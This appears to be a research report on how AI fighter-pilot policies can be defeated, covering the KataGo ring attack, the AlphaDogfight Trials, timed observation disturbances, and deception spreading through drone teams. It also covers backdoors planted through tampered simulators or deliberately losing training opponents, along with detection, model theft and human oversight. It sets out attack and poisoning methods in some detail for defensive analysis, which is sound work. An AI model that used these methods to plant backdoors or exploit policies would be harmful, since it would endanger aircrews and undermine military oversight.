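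An enemy aircraft could use this method against an AI pilot without deceiving any sensor. The harmful input would be accurate radar data, which sensor fusion would confirm.

The attack worked less well when the opponent had fewer ways to influence what its target saw. In a sumo game, where falling over loses, the adversarial policy knelt in the middle of the ring. It won 88 per cent of games against one target but only 62 and 45 per cent against two others, worse than normally trained opponents did. The attack did worse still with four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. About a dozen numbers can describe an enemy fighter's position and movement, and aerodynamics limits how it can change them, so a fighter may have fewer ways to influence what an AI pilot sees than a robot with many joints has to influence its opponent. But four-legged robots are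 also harder to topple, so the comparison between robots does not show how much the number of inputs mattered.

### The attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players capture an opponent's group of stones by surrounding it with their own. KataGo uses a neural network to judge positions and looks ahead before each move. It plays better when it examines more positions.

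The attackers had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. Their first adversarial policy took 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped the trick completely.

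The team then trained a new attacker against the patched program. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of KataGo's own, and would take about three weeks on a hundred GPUs. The attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. With 4,096 positions examined per move, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker, which human amateurs could beat, won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against it.

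KataGo improved only slowly as it looked further ahead. When it examined 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. This took over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, whereas an AI pilot in a dogfight has to choose its next command in a fraction of a second.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of these games and learned to repeat the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone.

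### Repairs that did not last

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that looked only a little way ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It went on to win 47 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

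Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design could not recognise large shapes. They found new attacks that beat all three, including one that won 78 per cent of games against the program with the new design. The table compares the attackers' success against the other targets with the computing power they used.

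| Target | Attacker's win rate | Positions examined by the target per move | Attacker's computing, as a share of the target's | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 97% | 4,096 | 14% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 91% | 512 | 6% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence, newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 | under 5% | Tseng and colleagues |
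| KataGo after nine rounds of defence, attacker from the last round | 42% | 65,536 | 26% | Tseng and colleagues |

The attack on the December 2023 version induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then exploited a rule against repeating positions. It did not use a ring. The defences still made attacks harder. For example, the attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender won only 4 per cent when its target examined 4,096 positions per move.

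After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But it had learned to resist those particular attacks without learning the general idea behind them. To a person, the different rings look much alike, and none is harder to deal with than the others. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist a known attack took little computing, while finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much.

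The two studies share several authors, but KataGo's developer confirmed the ring weakness independently, and other players have used it against several top Go programs. The weakness is therefore solid evidence that great skill does not guarantee robustness. However, the 97 per cent win rate in Go cannot be assumed to carry over to air combat. A Go player can see the whole board throughout and spend 200 moves preparing a trap while apparently losing, whereas a fighter that gives its opponent an advantage may be shot down before its trap works.

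### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In the best-known contest between AI pilots and a person, the person had very little time to look for weaknesses. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest for DARPA. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one, guns-only fights. The finals, held online from 18 to 20 August 2020, followed a practice tournament and two rounds against the laboratory's own programs. The teams faced the laboratory's programs on the first day and one another on the second, and the best four went into a knockout on the third.

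Heron Systems, a small company that is now part of Shield AI, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its program then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew using a virtual reality headset. The program won all five fights, which started from neutral positions.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, describes the contest's rules and the information each program received. Fifty times a second, the simulator gave each program the position, speed, attitude and remaining health of both aircraft, with no sensor errors. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone in front of the attacker's nose. An aircraft lost if its health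 ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet. DeMay and colleagues list the perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features, although they designed the pilot's display to provide equivalent information.

Five wins are also a small sample. A program that won only 55 per cent of its fights would win five in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

Heron's program usually won when the two aircraft first met, with very accurate gun attacks from the front. Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight, by turning sharply out of the plane in which the aircraft were circling. This may mean that Banger was starting to find a way to exploit the program's preference for the head-on shot, though one longer fight could easily be chance. An opponent with more time might have tried to make the program overshoot by leaving the line of attack late, or to lure it into a dive below 1,000 feet.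 These are guesses based on the rules, and Banger had only five fights to test such ideas, while the blocker that learned to lie down had 20 million time steps.

In the final, the average payoff of Lockheed Martin's program was (4 − 16)/20 = −0.6, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Both sides flew the same aircraft, so the value of the game was zero, and the program's exploitability was probably at least about 0.6, with a standard error of nearly 0.2. Heron's program may have been better overall, since its developers had not trained it to beat this one opponent. But Lockheed Martin's program had beaten a weapons course graduate 5–0 in a separate match, so its score against an expert pilot clearly did not show how it would do against its worst opponent.

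### Air-combat research in 2026

No one appears to have published a proper measurement of an air-combat policy's exploitability since then. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) found that the main limitations researchers reported were simplified sensors, narrow scenarios, unrealistically good communications and slow simulation. The lack of testing against an opponent trained to beat the finished policy was not among them.

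Of the 22 studies tabulated in one survey, eight list self-play among their main techniques and none lists training against a varied population of opponents. Half model no radar. Many pit identical aircraft against each other, so the policies never learn to fight an enemy with a faster jet or a longer-ranged missile. One reason for these simplifications is that the performance of military radars is usually classified, so open research cannot reproduce it.

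Long training times slow developers and, to a lesser extent, attackers. Pierron and Lahire report that some of Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight policies took nearly a month to train on a machine with 64 processors and 8 GPUs. Training an opponent against one frozen policy may be much quicker, judging by the blocker's 20 million training steps, but nobody has shown that the difference is as large for aircraft.

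An attacker could start from an existing simulator. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) introduces free software for training policies in combat beyond visual range, with flight models of the F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22 and adjustable sensors and weapons. Some of its opponents are scripted to follow fixed rules, so a policy that always beats them may only have learned the weaknesses of those rules.

### Disturbing observations at the right moment

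An opponent can also combine tactics with interference and disturb what the AI pilot observes only when a mistake would be expensive. Let Q(s, a) be the future reward that the policy can expect if it takes action a in situation s. The most that one wrong action can cost is

Δ(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a).

Suppose the reward is the chance of winning. While two aircraft are still far apart, the best turn might give a 50 per cent chance and the worst 49, so Δ is 0.01. With a missile close behind, the best turn might give 60 per cent and the worst 10, so Δ is 0.5. An enemy who interferes only in the second case gives the aircraft's monitors much less to detect. A five-minute fight at 50 decisions a second contains 15,000 decisions, so disturbing 1 per cent of them takes a total of three seconds of interference.

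The disturbances also have to reinforce one another, because a wrong command that lasts a fiftieth of a second hardly moves an aircraft, and errors in random directions mostly cancel. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose each disturbance based on the earlier ones, so that many small errors push the policy the same way. They tested it on video games, simulated robots and simulated football. The attack reduced the target's rewards by only about 3 per cent more than an earlier attack that also looked ahead. When they had no access to the target policy, they trained a substitute and attacked that first.

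In these tests, the attacker could write the disturbance directly into the policy's input. In the air, an enemy would have to create it with a transmitter, a decoy or a manoeuvre, and would have much less control over its exact form. The timing is easier to get right, because both sides can usually tell when the aircraft are about to meet or a missile is close, even without knowing the policy.

The defender can calculate Δ too. The software could require stronger agreement between sensors when the stakes are high, but that is also when it has the least time to wait for agreement.

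### Deception that spreads through a team

Aircraft that share information can also share mistakes, so an enemy that deceives one aircraft can mislead the whole team. Suppose an uncrewed jet receives a report of an enemy fighter in an area where the chance of finding one is 10 per cent, and such a report is nine times as likely when the fighter is real. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50 per cent. Two other jets then repeat the same report over the data link. If the software treats the repeats as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by nine twice more, and its estimate rises to 81:1, or nearly 99 per cent.

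Labelling each report with its original source would prevent this error, but other effects are harder to remove. If one jet turns to face the false fighter, a second may move to cover the gap, and a third may follow the second. The formation would then break up even though every aircraft was following its policy correctly. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that an enemy could plan such a sequence, keep each step small enough to escape notice, and let the effects build up until the team suddenly fails. It is a position paper that shows the danger is plausible but does not measure it.

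There is little experimental evidence on the other side either. Pierron and Lahire note that many studies of teams assume perfect or nearly perfect communication, and several recommend future tests with degraded links. A team can also compare views from different directions, as it can to expose false radar echoes. Sharing information therefore helps or hurts depending on whether the aircraft check one another's reports or merely pass them on.

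### Practising against a secret policy

The attackers in the robot and Go experiments could play against their target as often as they liked. An enemy air force cannot do that with a secret AI pilot unless it captures or steals a copy. This is the best objection to applying those experiments to war, and some of the Go results support it. When Wang and colleagues took the attacker they had trained against KataGo and tested it on two other strong Go programs without further training, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against the other.

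An opponent could record the AI pilot in earlier fights, exercises or test flights and train a substitute to imitate it. A five-minute fight provides thousands of examples of what the aircraft did, but consecutive examples are nearly identical, and the recordings show the aircraft's movements without its sensor data. They also contain only situations that have already arisen, so the substitute may copy the AI pilot's ordinary flying well and still behave differently in the rare situation where the real policy fails. Habits that appear in every fight, such as a preference for the head-on shot, would be much easier to copy.

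Looking for weaknesses that many policies share is more promising. Pelrine's wins over other Go programs show that a person can use the idea behind an attack against programs that the computed version fails to beat. Tseng and colleagues' newly designed program lost only 2.5 per cent of games to the original KataGo attacker, but 78 per cent after they trained the attacker further and let the program look further ahead. The programs shared a weakness, although each needed a slightly different attack. They had all learned in much the same way, by self-play, which may explain the shared weakness.

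An air force could therefore train its own AI pilots with standard methods, find out what beats them, and teach its human pilots the general idea. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one. Attacks might transfer less often between AI pilots than between Go programs, because air forces can use different sensors, simulators and rewards, whereas every Go program plays the same game.

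An opponent can also get some practice against AI pilots during a war. If it tried 20 different ideas, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a weakness, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Recognising which one had succeeded would take longer, because aircraft win and lose fights for many other reasons.

Frequent software updates should shorten the life of any attack. *SUB-PLAY* describes adversarial policies as highly targeted, giving up general skill to beat one opponent, and Wang and colleagues found that an attack on one version of KataGo did not always work on another. But the ring weakness survived 17 months of training against it, from December 2022 to May 2024. A new attacker then won 56 per cent of games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. An overnight update could therefore stop a specific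 sequence of manoeuvres without fixing the underlying mistake.

### Training against a varied population

A policy learns to beat the opponents it meets in training, so the obvious remedy is to train it against more kinds of opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this as a way to stop a policy from adapting too closely to one opponent. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a well-known version that keeps a growing collection of policies. Each round, it finds the best mixture of the policies collected so far, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds that policy to the collection.

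In rock-paper-scissors, the collection might start with rock. The best reply is paper, so paper is added. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so scissors is added next. With all three in the collection, the best mixture is one third of each, which no opponent can exploit. Self-play against the latest copy would have cycled through the three moves forever.

The finished player chooses among its tactics at random, and an AI pilot might have to do the same. If it always made the same turn in the same situation, an enemy who had seen the turn could prepare for it. Commanders who want their aircraft to behave predictably may not welcome the randomness.

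The method requires much more computing in games with more players. If each player has 20 policies, a duel has 400 pairings to evaluate and a four-player game has 160,000 combinations, each of which may need many simulated fights.

A varied set of training opponents is harder to obtain than a large one. The Applied Physics Laboratory trained its best AlphaDogfight program against its own earlier versions, usually choosing the more skilful ones. It ranked them with Elo ratings, the chess system that gives each player a single number. A single number cannot represent a cycle, since rock, paper and scissors would all have the same rating even though each always beats one of the others. Choosing opponents by skill would also tend to leave out the most dangerous kind. The blocker that lay on the ground and the Go player that amateurs could beat would both have rated poorly against most opponents.

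Gleave and colleagues had already seen the problem with too small a population when they trained the runner against only the blocker that lay on the ground. That blocker's win rate fell to about 10 per cent, but the runner forgot how to beat normal blockers. Adding normal blockers to the training mostly fixed this. The researchers then trained new blockers against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had, by tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues considered this some progress, because the new blockers could no longer win just by confusing the runner.

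Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both consider population training promising, but neither team tested it on KataGo. The closest evidence is the nine-round defence, which used a population of attackers and failed. Those attackers all used some form of ring, so developers would need ways to find weaknesses of different kinds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which can be much faster because it searches for situations where a policy fails instead of training an opponent. An air force could also ask separate teams and experienced human pilots to beat the current policy, then add every successful tactic to the policy's training.

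## Can it be corrupted or copied before it flies?

An air force that trains its AI pilot against many kinds of opponent will probably get some of those opponents, and perhaps the simulator too, from outside suppliers. A hostile supplier could use them to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a policy shows only when a chosen trigger appears. The policy would fly well in tests and fail when an enemy supplied the trigger. An enemy could also steal a copy of the policy to practise against.

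### Where an attacker could get in

The simulator determines what happens after every action the policy takes, so whoever writes it can shape what the policy learns without seeing the policy. The supplier of a training opponent has less influence, because its program can only make legal moves in the simulated fight. A contractor or cloud company that runs the training has the most influence, because it can directly change the policy's observations, actions and rewards.

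An attacker needs no special access to attack through public software libraries. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a late 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the name of a genuine PyTorch component. The installer gave priority to the public index, so it downloaded the malicious package, which sent user names and private files to the attacker. The attacker stole data and did not tamper with any model, but code that can read a developer's files can often change them too.

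Engineers may then have to shrink the policy to fit the aircraft's computer, for example by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite experiments on image and language models in which this rounding was the trigger. An air force therefore has to test the version that will fly as well as the one that came out of training.

An attacker can corrupt a policy even after its training is finished. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning, presents a way to plant a backdoor by editing the policy's parameters, with no further training. An attacker could do that on the aircraft, at a maintenance depot or through a false software update. Insiders already have some of this access. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, mention an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged its model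 training by altering code.

### How a policy learns a backdoor

Poisoning can simply make a policy worse, but its developers are likely to notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the policy learns it alongside its proper task. If an attacker alters a share β of the situations in training, the policy in effect maximises

J(π) = (1 − β)·J_normal(π) + β·J_trigger(π),

where J_normal is the reward it collects in ordinary situations and J_trigger the reward it collects when the trigger is present. If the trigger never appears in ordinary situations, the two goals don't conflict, and a large enough network can learn both.

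In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on Atari video games. They put a small square in the corner of 20,000 of the 80 million training frames, then gave the policy a reward of +1 if it took the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it didn't.

That method requires control of the rewards, which many simulators don't have access to. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need it. When the trigger appears and the policy takes the attacker's action, the tampered simulator continues normally. If the policy does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and acts at random. Random control gives worse results in almost any task, and certainly would in a dogfight, so the policy learns to take the attacker's action because doing so earns more reward.

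A training opponent can teach a policy the same lesson by losing on purpose. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), including a researcher from Australia's defence science agency, supplied an opponent that occasionally did nothing for four steps. If the policy responded with the attacker's chosen moves, the opponent played badly for a while. This earned the policy extra points, so it learned to make those moves in response to the pause.

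Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, assumed a dishonest developer who controls the whole training process. They trained one policy to win and another to lose quickly, then taught a single network to imitate both and switch to losing when its opponent stood still. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) distinguishes backdoors of this type, which an opponent's behaviour triggers, from those that need an altered observation. The first type is more worrying for air combat because an enemy pilot could trigger it with a manoeuvre that the AI pilot's sensors would report accurately.

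### What the experiments found

The table gives one result from each of these four experiments and from a fifth on a real robot, *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* by Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026). Figures in brackets are for untampered policies.

| Study and task | Share of training altered | Trigger | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues, Breakout | 0.025% | Square of 3 by 3 pixels | Lost a life after 660 frames (613) | Lost a life after 24 frames (723) |
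| Wang, Javed and colleagues, blocking game | Not stated | Opponent stands still | Won 49.9% (49.5%) | Won 17.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, Boxing | 3% | Opponent idle for four steps | Score of 82.6 | Score of 13.1 |
| Rathbun and colleagues, hopping robot | 1% | Extra number in the input | Score of 2,322 (2,085) | Took the attacker's action 94.1% of the time |
| Huang and colleagues, wheeled robot | 5% | Printed patch on the floor | Reached its goal in 89.1% of trials (91.1%) | Obeyed the trigger in 83.5% of trials |

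The first four rows are computer simulations, and some of the results are weaker than they look. The Boxing score fell to 13.1 only when the opponent spent 30 per cent of its time on the trigger, and was still 75.1 at 5 per cent. Policies with a memory responded to the trigger 91 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for policies that saw only the last ten frames. That is a problem for an AI pilot that has to remember an opponent it can no longer see. The tampering also cut one policy's normal score in the game Pong from 18.9 to 15.3, which an attentive developer might notice.

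Wang, Javed and colleagues also tested a race between two humanoid robots, in which the trigger cut the policy's win rate from 47 to 10 per cent. But most of the triggered races ended in ties, and the policy lost less often than before, so a backdoor with this effect isn't much use to an enemy.

The hopping robot's trigger was an extra number that the researchers set directly, which an enemy in the air could not do. But Rathbun and colleagues also used triggers that a camera could see, and transferred two tampered policies to real robots. One policy made its robot drive into another robot at an intersection. The second made its robot turn sharply, crash and drop the ball it was carrying. The success rates they report for these tasks, 92 and 93 per cent, come from simulations.

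Huang and colleagues give the best evidence of what happens when the attacker controls only some of the sensors. Their robot had a camera and a laser scanner, and the attacker could affect only the camera. Three older kinds of backdoor worked in 21 to 57 per cent of trials. The team's method reached 83.5 per cent by varying the printed floor pattern during training, so that the policy learned to respond to a family of patterns whatever the laser measured. Combining sensors therefore weakened simple backdoors but did not stop one designed to work despite the second sensor. However, the test used a slow indoor robot, and an AI pilot could not see a pattern on the floor from fighting range.

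The survey of known threats by Reese and colleagues covers hidden triggers in AI generally and includes no military case. They write that nobody is currently seeing such triggers in real use, and that their scans of models in public collections found no coordinated attack. However, a government that discovered a backdoor in a weapon would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and a backdoor that has never been triggered may remain undiscovered.

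### Why ordinary testing can miss it

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five manoeuvres, and a test opponent chooses each manoeuvre at random from 20. The chance that a given sequence of five matches the trigger is 1 in 20⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. A hundred test flights with 50 such sequences each would include 5,000 sequences, with about a 0.16 per cent chance that at least one matches the trigger.

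Simulation would produce the trigger more often, but testers might still not recognise it. A billion simulated fights with one sequence each would contain it about 310 times. If the AI pilot normally loses 5 per cent of its fights, those 310 defeats would be scattered among 50 million others. Real opponents don't choose at random, so they would produce a trigger that makes no tactical sense even less often.

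An alarm for unusual inputs might catch a trigger such as a coloured square that doesn't belong in the picture, but it would not catch an ordinary turn used as a trigger, because the turn is a normal input. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) argue in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* that the distinction between simple triggers and those within the normal range of inputs matters for both attack and defence.

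### Inspection and retraining

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models, because buyers often can't see how a supplier trained them. Research teams received collections of clean and tampered models and had to tell them apart. The programme's final report, published by Reese and colleagues in January 2026, describes two main methods.

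The faster method, weight analysis, is to check a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It works best on small models when the examiner has similar models to compare. An AI pilot's policy might be small enough, since it may take in only a short summary of the situation, but an air force would probably have to train the comparison models itself.

The other method, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computing, but was arguably more successful in TrojAI's tests, especially on larger models. Kiourti and colleagues tried an earlier version on their Breakout policies. It found something close to the real square when the trigger made the policy take one particular action, but failed when the trigger made the policy act at random. A trigger made of a sequence of manoeuvres would probably be harder to find, because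 the search would have to cover many moments instead of one picture. TrojAI included reinforcement learning, but its teams found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another.

The teams also found "natural" trojans, exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted. A model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as always associating cows with grass. The simulated runner that fell over when it saw a blocker lying down seems to have had a similar weakness. Searching for backdoors may therefore be worthwhile even when an air force trusts all its suppliers, though finding a trigger won't prove sabotage.

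Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance as an unsolved problem. More training on clean examples gives the policy no reason to change its response to the trigger if the trigger is absent from those examples. Liu and colleagues trained a tampered policy for 128,000 more steps against normal opponents, and its response rate fell only from 83 to 70 per cent. When Wang, Javed and colleagues retrained their policies, one improved from winning 24 per cent of triggered games to 39 per cent, while another got worse. Five hundred further rounds made almost no difference.

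Smith and Ingram recommend using digital signatures to check where each component came from. Signatures would have exposed the false PyTorch package if the installation program had checked for one. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was clean when it was approved, so a training opponent from a dishonest supplier would still pass the check.

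Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, because engineers can read the code. They admit this isn't infallible. Developers often add random disturbances to a simulator so that a policy will cope with the real world, and an attacker could hide the tampering among them. Many other defences need clean data for comparison, which an air force doesn't have if all its data came from a simulator that was tampered with. It could use recordings from real flights, but they would cover far fewer situations.

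### What a thief gains

A copy of the policy is more useful to an enemy for beating its tactics than for fooling its sensors. In RAND's test on small images, knowing everything about the model helped the attacker little, whereas the KataGo attacker lost nearly every game against programs it had not practised on.

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of attacks and defences by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), treats stealing a model as one of an attacker's possible basic aims. An attacker can send a model many inputs and train an imitation on its answers, but can hardly do that to an enemy aircraft in flight. Breaking into a supplier is more practical. Reese and colleagues describe how security researchers reached private models on Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models, through weaknesses in how it separated its customers from one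 another. They also cite Tesla's accusation that former engineers took the code of its Autopilot driving system to a Chinese firm.

An adversary could also copy the policy from a downed aircraft, as Iran's capture of a nearly intact RQ-170 suggests. The wreck would contain one version of the policy and the sensors that feed it. A contractor's network might hold the simulator, the reward function and several earlier versions, which a thief could use to work out how the next version is likely to behave. The owner will usually know that it has lost an aircraft and can change the policy, but it may not discover a network breach for months.

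### Encryption, erasure and variety

Encryption can protect a policy in storage or on its way to the aircraft. It protects less once the policy is running, because ordinary computers have to decrypt the policy's numbers to calculate with them. An enemy who captures the computer may not need to read those numbers. If the computer still accepts sensor data and returns commands, the enemy could train an adversarial policy against it. The computer should therefore be unable to start without a key that isn't stored permanently on board.

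Erasing that key is quicker than destroying every file, but the aircraft has to do it at the right time. A crash could disable the mechanism before the key is erased. If the aircraft erases the key too readily, an enemy might trick it into disabling its own AI pilot, perhaps by feeding it a false position in hostile territory so that it appears to have landed there. A remote operator could make the decision if the link were working, but an AI pilot flying alone would have to rely on its own sensors. Erasing the key on board also doesn't remove the copies on a contractor's network.

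An air force could also limit the value of a theft by flying several different policies. Suppose a fleet uses m policies in equal numbers and an enemy steals one. If the resulting attack succeeds with probability p against the stolen policy and q against the others, its average success across the fleet is

p/m + (1 − 1/m)q.

With four policies, the Go results (p = 0.97, q about 0.06) would give an average success rate of about 29 per cent. RAND's image-recognition results would give about 85 per cent, because the attacks caused wrong answers 92 per cent of the time on the known model and 82 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Variety therefore looks much more useful against attacks on tactics than against attacks on image recognition.

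The benefit of using different policies may not last, since further training enabled the KataGo attacker to also beat a Go program with a different design. The policies also need to differ in more than their starting values. If they all learned in one tampered simulator, they could all respond to the same trigger. Using separate simulators and training methods would reduce that risk, but the air force would have to build and test each policy separately, and each extra supplier would give attackers another opportunity to tamper with a policy.

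### Would an attacker choose ordinary sabotage instead?

Someone who can rewrite an AI pilot's training might find it easier to damage the aircraft in some other way. Liu and colleagues make this objection to earlier research, arguing that an attacker with the access it assumes would not need a backdoor. Smith and Ingram similarly say that ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get in. Known cases support this view, such as the more than 100 malicious models found on Hugging Face in early 2024, which carried conventional malware that could run when someone loaded the file.

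The objection is strongest when the attacker can change the aircraft's own software. A few lines of ordinary code can stay inactive until a chosen signal arrives, and they would work more reliably than a learned response. The main reason to train a backdoor into the network instead would be to hide it, because inspectors can read code but can't tell from a network's weights what it will do.

A learned backdoor is more useful than ordinary malicious code to an attacker who supplies only a simulator or a training opponent. That software never leaves the ground, so malicious code inside it would have to spread to other computers before it could affect the aircraft. A learned backdoor is part of the policy and reaches the aircraft with it. Newer experiments show that such a supplier can plant one without directly altering the policy or its rewards.

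Even so, an attacker who has broken into a contractor would probably do better to copy the policy than to plant a backdoor in it. After months of further training and several updates, the attacker may have no way to check before combat that the backdoor still works. Copying the policy leaves no changes for an inspector to find, and lets the attacker search for its natural weaknesses in private.

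## Would a human in the loop help?

An enemy who has found a weakness in a stolen policy still has to exploit it in flight, and a person might notice the aircraft behaving oddly and take over. Hitchens reported that Roper expected pilots in crewed fighters to develop an instinct for this. No published experiment seems to have tested that instinct against an enemy who is deceiving the AI. The closest evidence comes from air defence crews, who have supervised missile-firing software since the 1980s, and from studies of people who take advice from machines.

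### What the person would need

To correct an AI pilot, a person must be aboard the aircraft or have a working link to it. They also need information that the enemy hasn't falsified, enough time to use it, and some reason to suspect that the software is wrong.

A pilot on board can control the aircraft without a radio link, feel it turn and look outside. The supervisor of an uncrewed jet has to work remotely. A supervisor in a nearby fighter has a short link to the jet and a second set of sensors, which view the target from another angle and might expose a false radar echo. An operator on the ground who sees only what the jet reports will see the false echo too.

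The time a supervisor has to intervene depends mostly on range. Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other at 300 metres a second each. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, guns did damage at distances between 3,000 and 500 feet, and these fighters would cross that zone in about 1.3 seconds. An AI pilot that issues 50 commands a second would issue more than 60 in that time, before a supervisor could react to the first. At 60 kilometres, the same fighters would be 100 seconds from meeting. An enemy missile would shorten that time, but a person could still approve or refuse a shot.

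*Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes DARPA's proposal for a human to choose the overall strategy, the targets and perhaps the weapon, while the software handles the manoeuvres. This gives the person the decisions that allow the most thought. However, the person can do little about an opponent who has learned to beat the AI pilot's manoeuvres, because that fight may end in seconds.

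Some people in the industry expect even the slower decisions to speed up. Michael Hiatt is chief technology officer of Epirus, which promotes directed-energy weapons for shooting down drones. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports his view that humans will start in the loop and eventually end up outside it, as defenders get only seconds to respond. Epirus would benefit if armed forces accepted this view, but closing speeds support it at short range.

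### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, can run with a human in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot battery's software classified it as a radar-homing missile. The battery sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and no answer came. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

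The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributing causes. The software's criteria covered many types of missile from around the world, and narrower criteria based on Iraq's missiles might have excluded the Tornado. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider pattern of air traffic. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A minute was enough time for the crew to launch a missile, but they had no independent information and little reason to doubt the screen.

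After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human check, which failed eleven days later. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, describes the failure. Crews left the system in automatic but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the order triggered a launch. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18.

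*Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) gives a somewhat different account, based partly on a press summary of the investigation. In that version, two batteries reported what seemed to be the same missile, the matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. Matching reports from two batteries of the same type are weak confirmation, since whatever misleads one battery may mislead the other. In both versions, people had a chance to prevent the shot.

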